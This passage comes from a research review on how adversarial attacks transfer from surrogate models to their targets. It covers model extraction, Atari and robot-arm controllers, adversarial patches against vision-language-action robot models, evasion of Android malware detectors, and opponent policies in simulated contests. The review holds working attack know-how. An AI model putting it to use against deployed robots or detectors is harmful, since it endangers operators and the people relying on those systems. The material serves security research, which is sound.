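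For larger networks, small numerical errors corrupted some of the recovered values, so Jagielski and colleagues corrected those values with a round of training. On networks for handwritten digits with 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, the copies agreed with their victims on every test image. Agreement was 99.95% at 200,000 parameters and 99.31% at 400,000. At all four sizes, every image altered with PGD to fool the copy also fooled the victim.

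This is good evidence for the ceiling, the claim that an exact copy is as good as the victim itself. It is weaker evidence that attacks transfer better as the copy becomes more accurate, because transfer was already perfect for the least accurate copy. That copy also differs from an ordinary imitation with 99% agreement. The method measures slopes directly, so where its copy matches the victim's outputs, it also matches the gradients. An imitation trained on labels can match the outputs but have the wrong gradients, as copy A did.

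The method also needs much more access than most attackers have. It took roughly 600,000 to 4.8 million queries, each returning the network's raw outputs to double precision, and extending it to deeper networks would require solving several further problems. An attacker also generally couldn't confirm that she had succeeded. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. They also construct networks that respond only in a tiny part of the input space, and the number of queries needed to find that part can grow exponentially with the network's width.

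An intermediate option is to train the copy on the victim's gradients as well as its outputs, if the attacker can get them. In preliminary experiments by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of clothing, this raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%. They did not report the effect on transfer, but judging by the formula, transfer could improve by more than the fidelity figure would indicate.

### Measurements of fidelity and transfer together

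Few studies measure both fidelity and attack transfer for copies at several levels of fidelity. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate model stealing, found that many leave out fidelity and that there is no common way to measure transfer. Researchers use different attacks and run them on different inputs, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

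*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) is a useful exception. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim and uses a hardware flaw to infer some of the bits that store the victim's weights. She then trains a surrogate of the same architecture on about 8% of the usual training data, using the leaked bits to restrict its weights. She never sees the victim's outputs. Rakin and colleagues made surrogates with different amounts of leaked information, used PGD on each one to alter images, and measured the victim's accuracy on those images, where lower accuracy means a better attack.

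| Victim and task | | No leaked bits | Some leaked bits | Most leaked bits | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs in 10 classes | Fidelity | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 100% |
| | Victim's accuracy | 62.6% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-11, same photographs | Fidelity | 71.5% | 82.7% | 86.6% | 100% |
| | Victim's accuracy | 62.1% | 35.9% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| ResNext-50, photographs in 100 classes | Fidelity | 34.0% | | 64.1% | 100% |
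| | Victim's accuracy | 42.7% | | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | Fidelity | 98.0% | | 98.8% | 100% |
| | Victim's accuracy | 68.3% | | 43.5% | 4.3% |

For each victim, higher fidelity goes with a better attack, which is the strongest support for the trend in any of these studies, though the relation is far from linear. Against the first victim, raising fidelity from 74% to about 78% with fewer leaked bits lowered accuracy under attack by only about eight points, but the next nine points of fidelity lowered it by nearly fifty. Individual surrogates mostly follow the same ranking, with small exceptions. Against another network, ResNet-34, for example, a surrogate with 86.1% fidelity cut accuracy to 5.3%, while one with 88.2% cut it only to 7.6%.

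Across different tasks, higher fidelity did not always mean a stronger attack. A surrogate with 64% fidelity was enough to nearly destroy its victim's performance on the 100-class photographs, while one with 98.8% fidelity left the road-sign classifier with 43.5% accuracy. Rakin and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to the larger size of the road-sign images. The road-sign fidelity figures are also misleading, because road signs are easy to classify. The surrogate with no leaked bits classified 98.7% of them correctly and the victim 99.1%, so the two had to agree on nearly all of them. That surrogate had 98% fidelity even though it had learned nothing from the victim except its architecture. Fidelity is therefore useful only when compared with the agreement between the victim and an independently trained model.

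The experiment also can't show that fidelity itself improved the attacks. Leaked weights make a surrogate's outputs more like the victim's, but they probably make its gradients more similar too, and Rakin and colleagues didn't measure gradient alignment. If an attacker raised fidelity by the same amount using only recorded outputs, the attack might improve less.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, trained ordinary networks and spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses, and copied both kinds by querying them for labels. On ordinary images, the copies mostly matched both kinds of original about equally well, so agreement on those images would not have predicted the difference in how well attacks transferred. Targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label, transferred to the spiking networks 54% less often than to the ordinary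 ones. On random images, the copies also agreed with the spiking networks 38% less often on average.

Most of the gap in agreement on random images came from noise. The spiking networks turn each image into random pulses, so the same image can get a different label each time. For random images given to the spiking digit classifier, the most common label came up only 64% of the time, so no copy could have agreed with single answers more often than that. After Moshruba and Parsa allowed for this limit, the gap shrank from 38% to 8%. When the attacker queried each digit image five times and trained on the most frequent label, targeted attacks transferred as well as they did to the ordinary network. The noisy labels had evidently made the copy worse at predicting how the victim would label altered images, even though it still did well on ordinary ones. Attacks on the ordinary networks had a further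 advantage because the copies shared their architecture.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether a stolen model with high fidelity really behaves like its target. It claims to be the first study to do this using the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. It compares these models on fairness and on how much their predictions vary, but not on whether attacks transfer.

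### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

If the training data don't determine some of a model's responses, chance will, as it did for the weight on $x_2$. Katzir and Elovici tested how much this matters in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021). They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on the same handwritten digits, with the same architecture and algorithm, differing only in their random starting weights. They then made 100,000 altered images that fooled the surrogate and tried each one on every victim.

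On average, an altered digit fooled 8% of the victim networks, and an altered photograph from a ten-class set fooled 36%. Katzir and Elovici did not report how often the networks agreed on unaltered digits, but networks of this kind usually get about 99% right, and any two that accurate must agree on at least 98%.

They also made matching sets of altered photographs on two surrogates that again differed only in their starting weights. The two sets both succeeded or both failed in 80% of trials, but in many of those trials both failed. Among images that fooled at least one victim, the results matched 27% of the time. An attacker could therefore train two surrogates by the same procedure and find that their attacks work on different victims.

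Katzir and Elovici go too far in concluding that transfer poses little threat in practice because an attacker cannot know in advance whether a given altered image will work. One reason is that their method finds images just across the surrogate's decision boundary, so even a small difference in the victim's boundary can make them fail. Demontis and colleagues instead pushed each image as far into the wrong class as the perturbation budget allowed, because such attacks are known to transfer better. An attacker who can tolerate some failures would also care more about the average success rate than about any single attempt.

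One of their results suggests that similarity alone does not determine whether an attack transfers. They tried the same altered digits on 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees and work differently from neural networks. The images fooled 74% of the forests on average, but only 8% of the networks that were nearly identical to the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues had already found a likely reason in random forests trained on digits. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an almost invisible change could alter its output. A very sensitive victim can therefore be easier to fool using a dissimilar surrogate than a less sensitive victim is using a close copy.

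### Victims and surrogates trained in different ways

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), a study of nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, found no reliable relation between a surrogate's own robustness and the success of its attacks on other models. A positive relation was plausible because a robust surrogate forces the attacker to find more robust changes. The study used ten surrogates that developers had hardened against attacks, from the least to the most robust, and attacked other hardened classifiers through each. The correlation between robustness and success ranged from $-0.5$ to 0.5 depending on the attack. With ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate relation.

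Attacks transferred better when the surrogate and the victim were either both hardened or both ordinary. On ten-class photographs, hardened victims misclassified 12.3% of images without an attack, 14.8% on average under attacks from ordinary surrogates, and 19.4% to 21.3% under attacks from hardened ones. Ordinary victims misclassified 77.4% on average under attacks from ordinary surrogates, but at most 28.2% under attacks from hardened ones. Fenaux and colleagues use these results to analyse a game in which the defender may conceal whether a model is hardened. The results imply that an ordinary copy of a hardened victim could match most of its decisions on clean images and still produce attacks that transfer poorly.

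A similar mismatch has the opposite effect when the victim was trained by reinforcement learning. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by two methods. In supervised learning, the network was given the correct label for each image. In reinforcement learning, the network output a label, sometimes chosen at random, and received a reward if it was correct. The two networks had the same architecture and training images. The supervised network classified 90.7% of test images correctly, and the reinforcement-trained network 88.5%. The table gives each network's accuracy on images that PGD altered to fool networks of each kind.

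| Victim | Images altered on a supervised network | Images altered on a reinforcement-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.8% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8.3% | 48.8% |

The supervised network was a much better surrogate, even for attacking the reinforcement-trained one. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. During an attack on the supervised network, the gradient pointed in much the same direction from one step to the next, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the gradient was about a sixth as large and the cosine was around $-0.2$, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one. The reinforcement-trained network still had weaknesses, but its own gradients were of little use for finding them.

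For PGD, a perfect copy of the reinforcement-trained network would be a worse surrogate than a less faithful supervised one, much as with Papernot and colleagues' hardened digit classifier. An exact copy still sets the ceiling on attack success, because an attacker who has one can use other methods. Under a stronger gradient attack, the reinforcement-trained network lost most of its apparent advantage, classifying 16.7% of images correctly compared with 15.4% for the supervised one.

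### Transferring a way of attacking

All these attacks fix the altered input in advance. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared this with transferring an attack policy, a model that decides what to change next based on its changes so far. The targets were Android malware detectors. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning against a surrogate detector to add harmless code to a malicious program step by step and choose when to submit the result. It could submit up to 20 versions of each program to the real detector, which returned only a verdict. For comparison, McFadden and colleagues submitted the finished programs that had fooled the surrogate, and ran an attack that made its choices at random.

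| Surrogate | Programs that had fooled the surrogate | Learned policy, up to 20 queries | Random choices, up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, inputs and training period as the victim | 59.4% | 96.6% | 62.6% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 59.4% |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that a learned policy for evading a detector transfers better than specific evasive programs do. The evidence supports this, but part of the policy's advantage comes from being allowed repeated attempts. Averaged over all pairings, random choices with 20 queries did 16 points better than the transferred programs, nearly half of the policy's lead. Learning accounted for almost all of the difference only when the surrogate closely resembled the victim. The policy also needed up to three queries on average to overtake the transferred programs, so an attacker with a single attempt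 would have no clear reason to prefer it.

A closer surrogate helped both kinds of attack. When the surrogate differed from the victim in type, inputs and training period, the learned policy's success rate fell to 73.0%, about three quarters of its original level, and the transferred programs' rate fell to 41.3%, about 70% of its original level. In relative terms, the policy depended only slightly less on the match. Its main advantage was that it still succeeded often when the match was poor.

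The only detector trained by reinforcement learning was the hardest to attack. When the surrogate differed from it in all three respects, transferred programs fooled it 4.2% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the policy. McFadden and colleagues think its decisions are the least similar to those of the other detectors because its training is unusual. With the image classifiers, by contrast, attacks from supervised surrogates transferred very well to victims trained by reinforcement learning. However, Zou and colleagues kept the architecture and training images the same and allowed changes to every pixel, while the malware attacks could only add code. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore does not predict how well attacks transfer.

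### From single decisions to controllers

At any one step, a controller with a fixed set of actions is much like a classifier, so the formula for transfer applies to it directly. As with classifiers, a copy trained on normal operation can differ from the victim on inputs that normal operation doesn't produce. In CartPole, for example, the pole's angle and speed vary together in ways that depend on how the victim balances it, but an attacker may change one without the other.

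Random behaviour limits fidelity, as it did for the spiking networks. If a victim samples its actions and chooses left with probability 0.51, no copy can predict more than 51% of its choices in that state. Low agreement on single actions may therefore be a poor measure of the copy's quality, which is one more reason to compare probabilities.

The findings on reinforcement-trained classifiers may matter most, since most of the controllers in this literature are trained with reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, so a clone might have steadier gradients than the victim it imitates, which would make it a better basis for a simple attack. No experiment on controllers has tested this directly. The demonstration-guided attacks on simulated cars and drones can't settle the question, because their surrogate was trained largely by reinforcement and was not a close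 imitation.

The biggest difference is how successes at single steps add up. Suppose an altered observation changes the victim's action 8% of the time, the average rate for Katzir and Elovici's digits. If steps were independent, the attacker would have a 98% chance of changing at least one action in 50 steps, which is enough if one mistake at any time causes a crash. If she needed ten wrong actions in a row, even a rate of 36% would give her only about a one in 27,000 chance. But steps are not independent. Katzir and Elovici found that success depended much more on the original image than on the particular alteration. Successive observations in a game or on a road are often nearly the same, so attacks on them should tend to succeed or fail together. This makes long runs of wrong actions more likely, and a single success less certain, than if steps were independent.

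Some mistakes also cost much more than others. For a victim that samples its actions, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the observation, the loss of return from small changes is approximately

$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,R_t\right],\qquad h_t=\nabla_o\sum_a p_o(a)\,Q(s_t,a)$$

Here $o$ is the observation at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the true state, which the attack does not alter. The term $R_t$ is the cosine between the attacker's change to the observation and the direction that lowers the expected Q-value fastest. Alignment therefore matters most at steps where a small change in the observation shifts the victim towards much worse actions.

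The formula also shows that the attacker needs the Q-values, which a copy of the victim's actions leaves out. With two actions, the line along which $h_t$ points depends only on how the victim's probabilities change, and the Q-values determine which way along it the attacker should go. With three or more actions, the Q-values affect the line itself, so a perfect copy of the victim's behaviour is not enough to find it. This fits the experiment in which an attacker with the victim's own gradients but scrambled information about which states were unsafe did less damage than random noise in one drone task. At the Cologne junction, by contrast, the attacker knew the right direction before she trained any copy.

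Finally, an attacker who can see what the controller does after each altered observation can use every step as a query and abandon changes that don't work. The malware experiments suggest that such feedback can make up for much of what a poor surrogate gets wrong. But a malware detector applies the same rule from the same starting point to each version of a program, while a controller has moved on to a new state by the time the attacker sees its response.

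## Weaknesses that many controllers share

Controllers for the same task learn from similar situations and rewards, often with the same network design, so they may fail in the same ways. If they do, an attacker could use a model of any of them, and a more accurate model of the target would help little.

### Atari players trained separately

Huang and colleagues tested attacks between separately trained controllers in four Atari games. For each game and each of three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), they trained five controllers from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored well. They attacked each controller with FGSM, taking the gradients from the victim itself, from another controller trained with the same algorithm, or from one trained with a different algorithm. None of the other controllers had learned from the victim's behaviour.

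The attacks did the most damage when they used the victim's own gradients, less with those of a controller trained by the same algorithm, and least with those of a controller trained by a different algorithm. Even in the last case, they lowered scores substantially in most games, especially at larger budgets.

This ordering supports the claim that closer surrogates give better attacks on average. The victim matches itself perfectly, and a controller trained with the same algorithm is probably closer to it than one trained with a different algorithm. But Huang and colleagues did not measure how often any two controllers agreed, so we can only infer how close they were from how they were trained. All the controllers also had the same network architecture, which probably helped the attacks transfer. No surrogate imitated its victim, so we can't tell from this experiment how much imitation would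 have added.

One kind of attack changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it worked nearly as well when computed from a surrogate trained with a different algorithm as when computed from the victim's own gradients. In one Pong frame, the attack added a fake ball below the real one. Any good Pong controller has to follow the ball, so a fake ball should mislead most of them, however they were trained. The surrogate's fidelity probably matters least when an attack exploits something that every controller must rely on to do the task.

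### Directions that recur

Controllers may share weaknesses even when they are trained on different tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports that controllers learn similar adversarial directions in different tasks, which are formally described as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An adversarial direction is a pattern of input changes to which a controller is unusually sensitive. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, takes this finding as evidence that what controllers learn has a roughly linear structure.

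The 2024 paper measures something narrower, which is how far a single controller keeps the same sensitive direction over time. For a set of states $X$, let $g_s$ be the gradient that most quickly moves the controller away from its preferred action in state $s$, and let

$$L_X=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s\in X} g_s g_s^{\top}$$

The unit vector $v_X$ that maximises $v^\top L_X v$ is the direction to which the controller is most sensitive on average over $X$. To compare a second set of states $Y$ with the first, Korkmaz computes

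$$\Lambda(Y,X)=\frac{v_Y^\top L_X v_Y}{v_X^\top L_X v_X}$$

This measure equals 1 if the direction found on $Y$ works as well on $X$ as the best direction for $X$. For two sets of states from ordinary play, it was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. When an attack altered the observations, it fell to between 0.69 and 0.95 in Freeway and between 0.04 and 0.34 in Pong, depending on the attack. A single direction can therefore work for most of a Freeway game, but the sensitive direction of a Pong controller changes a good deal, and more so under attack.

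Korkmaz also found that controllers hardened against attacks had different sensitive directions from ordinary ones, and that the hardened controllers' directions varied much more over time. An ordinary controller may therefore be a poor guide to a hardened one, even if both play the same game well. Fenaux and colleagues found the same problem with image classifiers.

### Robot arms that learned from demonstrations

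In the robot-arm experiments by Kalra and colleagues, how much separately trained controllers shared weaknesses depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The controllers are a plain behaviour-cloning network, a recurrent network, an implicit model that searches for the action it scores best, a diffusion policy that refines a random action step by step, and VQ-BeT, a transformer that picks from a learned set of movements. The last column gives the range across attacks built on surrogates of the other four types.

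| Task and victim | No attack | Random noise | Victim's own gradients | Another controller of its type | Controllers of other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, plain | 97 | 100 | 7 | 77 | 93–100 |
| Cube, recurrent | 95 | 41 | 0 | 23 | 11–34 |
| Cube, implicit | 76 | 76 | 69 | 83 | 77–79 |
| Cube, diffusion | 100 | 100 | 47 | 97 | 99–100 |
| Cube, VQ-BeT | 100 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Can, plain | 76 | 72 | 0 | 2 | 1–47 |
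| Can, recurrent | 90 | 83 | 5 | 48 | 11–57 |
| Can, diffusion | 97 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 31–88 |
| Can, VQ-BeT | 97 | 93 | 1 | 30 | 50–91 |
| Nut, plain | 50 | 64 | 0 | 7 | 4–63 |
| Nut, recurrent | 51 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0–4 |
| Nut, diffusion | 96 | 96 | 1 | 12 | 87–93 |
| Nut, VQ-BeT | 59 | 68 | 2 | 10 | 22–47 |

The table omits the implicit model on the can and nut tasks, where it almost never succeeded even without an attack.

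On the nut task, a separately trained controller of the victim's type was nearly as useful to the attacker as the victim itself. The victim's success rates were at most 11 percentage points higher than under the attack with full access, so even a perfect copy could have helped the attacker only a little more. On the cube task, using a separately trained controller made the attack almost useless against three of the five types. The diffusion policy succeeded 47% of the time when the attack used the victim's own gradients and 97% when it used those of another diffusion policy. A faithful copy might have helped the attacker a lot on this task.

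Kalra and colleagues point out that lifting a cube leaves more room for error than fitting a nut onto a peg. A perturbation that transfers only partly may therefore cause failure on the nut task but not the cube task, even if the controllers' weaknesses overlap just as much in both. The recurrent controller had the study's largest transfer loss on the cube task, 88%, but this is a misleading sign of shared weakness because random noise alone accounts for most of it.

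Surrogates of the victim's own type usually did better than the average of the others, which again fits the trend. The clearest case is the diffusion policy on the nut task, where surrogates of other types barely beat noise. But the best surrogate was sometimes of another type. On the can task, using a diffusion policy as the surrogate cut the recurrent controller's success to 11%, while using another recurrent controller cut it only to 48%. All five types used the same kind of image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the camera images. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the attacks transferred because of this shared kind of encoder, similar training or the task itself.

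### One substitute and several attacks

The Pong results in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* show how much success can depend on the attack method, even with the same surrogate. The surrogate was trained with the algorithm A2C, and its network differed from those of the four victims. Without an attack, the victims won by about 20 or 21 points, and the worst possible score is −21. FGSM brought all four down to about −20 when it used their own gradients, but left them between 18.4 and 20.3 when it used the surrogate. The paper's own attack, which takes earlier perturbations into account when computing the next one, brought them down to between −16.1 and −19.0 through the surrogate. The FGSM results alone might have suggested that the surrogate was too unlike the victims to be useful.

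Similarity between training algorithms didn't help much either. A2C is closely related to A3C, the algorithm used to train one of the victims. Five other attacks through the substitute gave intermediate scores, so differences between victims could have been visible. Under each of these attacks, the A3C player was the least or second least affected of the four victims. This is only weak evidence against the trend, because the A3C player was also the hardest to damage with full access under three of the five attacks.

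The paper claims that the choice of substitute makes little difference in Pong and Qbert, based on tests of one to three substitutes that always included A2C. The other two, ACER and ACKTR, are actor-critic algorithms like A2C, meaning they train a controller together with an estimate of how well it is doing. The Qbert scores are also unreliable. For every attack and victim, the average score for attacks through a substitute is identical to the average for attacks with full access, and the paper elsewhere gives a score of 599 for a case listed among these averages as 51.

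### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a large model already trained on images and text, and often adapt the same published model to different tasks. These controllers are therefore more likely to share weaknesses than Atari-playing controllers trained from scratch.

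Recent attacks on these models place a patch, a pattern that is the same for every task, in the camera's view. The attacker develops the patch on one surrogate and tries it on other models. The results below come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of robot-arm tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long).

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, looked for shared structure directly. They fed the same images to a surrogate and a target model and tried to predict the target's visual features from the surrogate's with a single linear map. The map explained about 65% of the variance ($R^2\approx0.654$), and some combinations of features matched almost perfectly. They then assumed that the features satisfy $f_V(x)=f_S(x)A+e(x)$, where the error $e$ changes by at most $\eta$ when the patch is added. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by $\Delta_S$ and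 the target's by $\Delta_V$, then

$$\lVert\Delta_V\rVert\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta_S\rVert-\eta$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the least by which $A$ stretches any direction. A large enough change in the surrogate's features would then have to change the target's features too.

The measured $R^2$ doesn't establish this guarantee, because a map can explain 65% of the variance and still send some directions to zero, which makes $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ zero. Lu and colleagues describe the shared part of the features as low-dimensional, so this is a real possibility. A change in features also doesn't necessarily make the robot fail.

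Their experiments are better evidence. A patch developed on a version of OpenVLA cut the average success rate of a related model, OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, from 98.25% to 5.75%. Six versions of earlier attacks left it between 41.25% and 69.25%. A patch developed on an OpenVLA model trained on real-world recordings reduced the victim's success rate in simulation to 40.25%. Both victim and surrogate belong to the OpenVLA family, so these results provide little evidence about unrelated models.

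The same experiments also show an advantage for surrogates closer to the target. Lu and colleagues used a surrogate trained on the Long suite to attack four more versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on a single suite. Four of the six earlier attacks cut task success on Long from 94% to 3% or 4%, but left it between 57% and 95% on the other suites. When the surrogate had instead learned from real-world recordings, the same four attacks left success on Long at 80% or more, so the difference is not simply due to Long's tasks being easier to disrupt.

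### How far a patch carries

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, tested less closely related models. Their surrogate was an OpenVLA model trained on Spatial. The other eleven models were three more OpenVLA models and four each of two other designs, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The most transferable of the earlier attacks made the surrogate fail every time, but the other models failed only 37.53% of the time on average. That average combines two very different results, which the table separates by model design. The table gives average failure rates in percent, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

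| Patch | The surrogate | Other OpenVLA models | UniVLA models | CronusVLA models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 29 | 5 | 8 |
| Random noise | 27 | 34 | 7 | 10 |
| Picture of a robot arm | 66 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Best earlier attack | 100 | 96 | 18 | 13 |
| VLA-Hijack | 100 | 100 | 74 | 21 |

Within the OpenVLA family, the earlier attack's success hardly depended on having the right model. The other three models, though trained on different suites of tasks, still failed 96% of the time. Across the other two designs, the failure rate averaged 15.5%, compared with 8.2% under random noise.

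Fu and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks rely too much on how the surrogate encodes its actions, which differs between designs. Their attack targets how the model finds the robot's arm in the image, a step they think all these models share. It transferred much better to UniVLA but only slightly better to CronusVLA, so this weakness is less universal than they suggest.

Two of their other results count against the claim that the more faithful of any two surrogates gives the better attack. The UniVLA model trained on Goal failed 63.8% of the time when they worked out the patch on that same model, but 78.0% of the time when they used a patch from the UniVLA model trained on Object. The attacker could hardly have a more faithful model than the victim itself. The picture of a robot arm, which needed no surrogate, produced an average failure rate of 23.45% over the twelve models. That was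 higher than the 18.27% to 21.02% that eight earlier attacks produced when the attacker worked out the patch on real-world images. VLA-Hijack reached 63.68% in that test.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports attacks on a wider range of designs. Three of its five controllers are world action models, which also use predictions of how the scene will change. The other two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, are vision-language-action models. The surrogate was FastWAM, a world action model. The table compares a random patch, an earlier attack called PASA-KV and one of the two versions of Liu and colleagues' patch, all placed in the same positions. It gives the controllers' average success rates in percent, so lower numbers again mean a stronger attack.

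| Controller | No patch | Random patch | PASA-KV | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 36.00 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 76.00 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 76.25 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 81.25 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 72.75 | 24.25 |

With the new patch, π0 succeeded less often than the surrogate. After subtracting the damage done by a random patch, the new patch did more harm to each of the other four controllers (38 to 52 points) than to the surrogate (27 points). This is partly because the surrogate had less success left to lose after the random patch. Still, a controller can be more vulnerable to a patch than the model the attacker used to develop it.

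The new patch's position also mattered a great deal. The robot's success rates were 24% to 49% when the patch lay near an object the robot had to handle, compared with 50% to 80% when it lay at the most harmful of three fixed positions elsewhere on the table. An attacker needs to know the robot's task to choose the position, but not how its controller works.

### Overfitting and inaccuracy

An attack that works on the surrogate may fail on the victim because the surrogate is inaccurate and responds differently to changes in the input. Better data on the victim could correct this. The attack may also fail because it overfitted to the surrogate, exploiting its peculiarities when it could have exploited weaknesses that both models share. In that case, a different attack developed on the same surrogate might succeed against the victim.

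PASA-KV and the new patch show how large the effect of overfitting can be. They did almost equal damage to FastWAM, but the other four controllers still succeeded 76.6% of the time on average under PASA-KV and only 39.1% under the new patch. Both attacks used FastWAM as the surrogate, so how closely it matches the other controllers cannot explain the difference. If Liu and colleagues had tried only PASA-KV, they could easily have blamed the surrogate for the attack's weaker effect on those controllers.

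A researcher can test what fidelity contributes by keeping the attack fixed and changing the surrogate. The natural control is a model that has never been fitted to the victim but has the same architecture as the fitted surrogate and is about as good at the task. Any extra damage done through the fitted surrogate can then be attributed to fitting. The researcher also needs to check that the fitted surrogate matches the victim more closely than the control does on altered observations, or a null result will mean little. Several models of each kind would be better than one, since random starting weights can change how well an attack transfers.

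A simple calculation shows what the control can reveal. Suppose each controller's gradient is the sum of a part common to all controllers for the task and a part of its own at right angles to it. Let all the gradients have the same length, let the common part account for a share $c$ of the squared length, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the surrogate's own part and the victim's. The gradient alignment between the two, which determines how much of a small attack carries over, is then

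$$R=c+(1-c)\rho$$

For an unfitted model, $\rho$ is about zero and $R=c$, so fitting can add at most $1-c$. A perfect copy raises the alignment from 0.9 to 1 if controllers share 90% of the squared gradient, and from 0.1 to 1 if they share 10%.

An attack that followed only the common part would have an alignment of $\sqrt c$ with every victim, however poor the surrogate. At $c=0.25$, the alignment is 0.5, twice that of an unfitted model's full gradient. A fitted surrogate's full gradient would do better only if $\rho$ were above one third. An attacker who can find the common part can therefore gain more by avoiding overfitting than by modestly improving the surrogate's fidelity.

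The attacks in this section all used models that had not been fitted to their victims, so they can't show whether fitting would have made the attacks more successful. Inkawhich and colleagues tested both kinds of model, as did Xiao and colleagues, but imitating the victim clearly helped only in Xiao and colleagues' driving simulator. In the study of safe robot controllers, switching demonstrators did not test the effect of fitting, because the surrogate imitated none of them closely.

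The robot-arm results suggest running the comparison next on the cube task. On the nut task, attacks computed from an unfitted controller of the victim's type did nearly as much damage as attacks computed from the victim's own gradients, so a fitted copy could hardly improve on them. On the cube task, the same gap was 70 points for the plain network, 50 for the diffusion policy and 59 for VQ-BeT, so a closer copy could do much better.

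## Attackers that act as opponents in the controller's environment

An attacker who alters observations usually needs a copy of the victim to compute gradients, but one who acts as an opponent can instead play the victim many times and keep the strategies that win. A copy can still replace some of those games or help her learn faster from them. How accurate it must be depends on how she uses it.

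### Learning from games against the victim

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues took controllers trained to play two-player contests, froze them so that they stopped learning, and trained opponents to beat them using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Since a frozen victim is part of the opponent's environment, the opponent can learn to exploit it by trial and error, without an explicit model of it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this kind of attack also doesn't require access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards.

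The opponents often win without playing well. In You Shall Not Pass, a simulated humanoid tries to run past another that blocks its way. Gong, Yang and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022), describe blockers that never stand up and lie on the ground in odd positions, while the runner fails to reach the line. To test how much this depends on what the victim observes, they held constant the part of its input that describes the opponent. Against opponents trained by an earlier method, the runner's success rate rose from 28% to 99%, and in Kick And Defend, a penalty shootout, the share of rounds in which the kicker avoided defeat rose from 23% to 94%. These opponents won mainly by giving the victim confusing observations. Against Gong and colleagues' own opponent, the runner's success rate rose only from 18% to 40%, so that opponent must have relied partly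 on something else, perhaps on physically blocking the runner.

Training such an opponent commonly takes around 20 million steps of play in these contests. That much play is practical in a simulator but not against a physical car. The owner of an online system can also limit how often anyone plays against it. Casper (2021) argues in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that recordings of a victim's ordinary behaviour may be much easier to get than games against it. An attacker could use these recordings to build a model of the victim.

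### Three uses for a model

The opponent can practice against a model of the victim instead of the victim itself. It can also use the model to predict the victim's next action while playing the real victim, or to estimate how the victim values the current state and so detect when the victim is in a weak position.

Errors in the copy of the controller hurt an attack most when the opponent trains against the copy, because the opponent may learn to exploit a weakness that the real controller doesn't have. The simulation lemma covers this case.

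A model can be less accurate and still useful when the attacker uses it to forecast the victim's actions rather than to practice against. Suppose a goalkeeper dives left and right equally often, and a kicker has two models of it, one that predicts the correct side 70% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. A kicker that learns from its results will soon find that the second model is nearly always wrong, expect the opposite of what it predicts, and be right 90% of the time. The second model is therefore the better forecaster, although it would be a terrible practice partner. Casper makes the same point about value estimates, where bias matters little as long as the estimates don't vary too erratically, because the attacker's network can learn to correct for it.

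There is also a limit to what any forecast can add. Let $m(s)$ be whatever a model computes from the state $s$, and suppose that the opponent observes the whole state. Then

$$\max_{\mu(a\mid s,\,m(s))} W_V^{\mu}(s_0)=\max_{\mu(a\mid s)} W_V^{\mu}(s_0)$$

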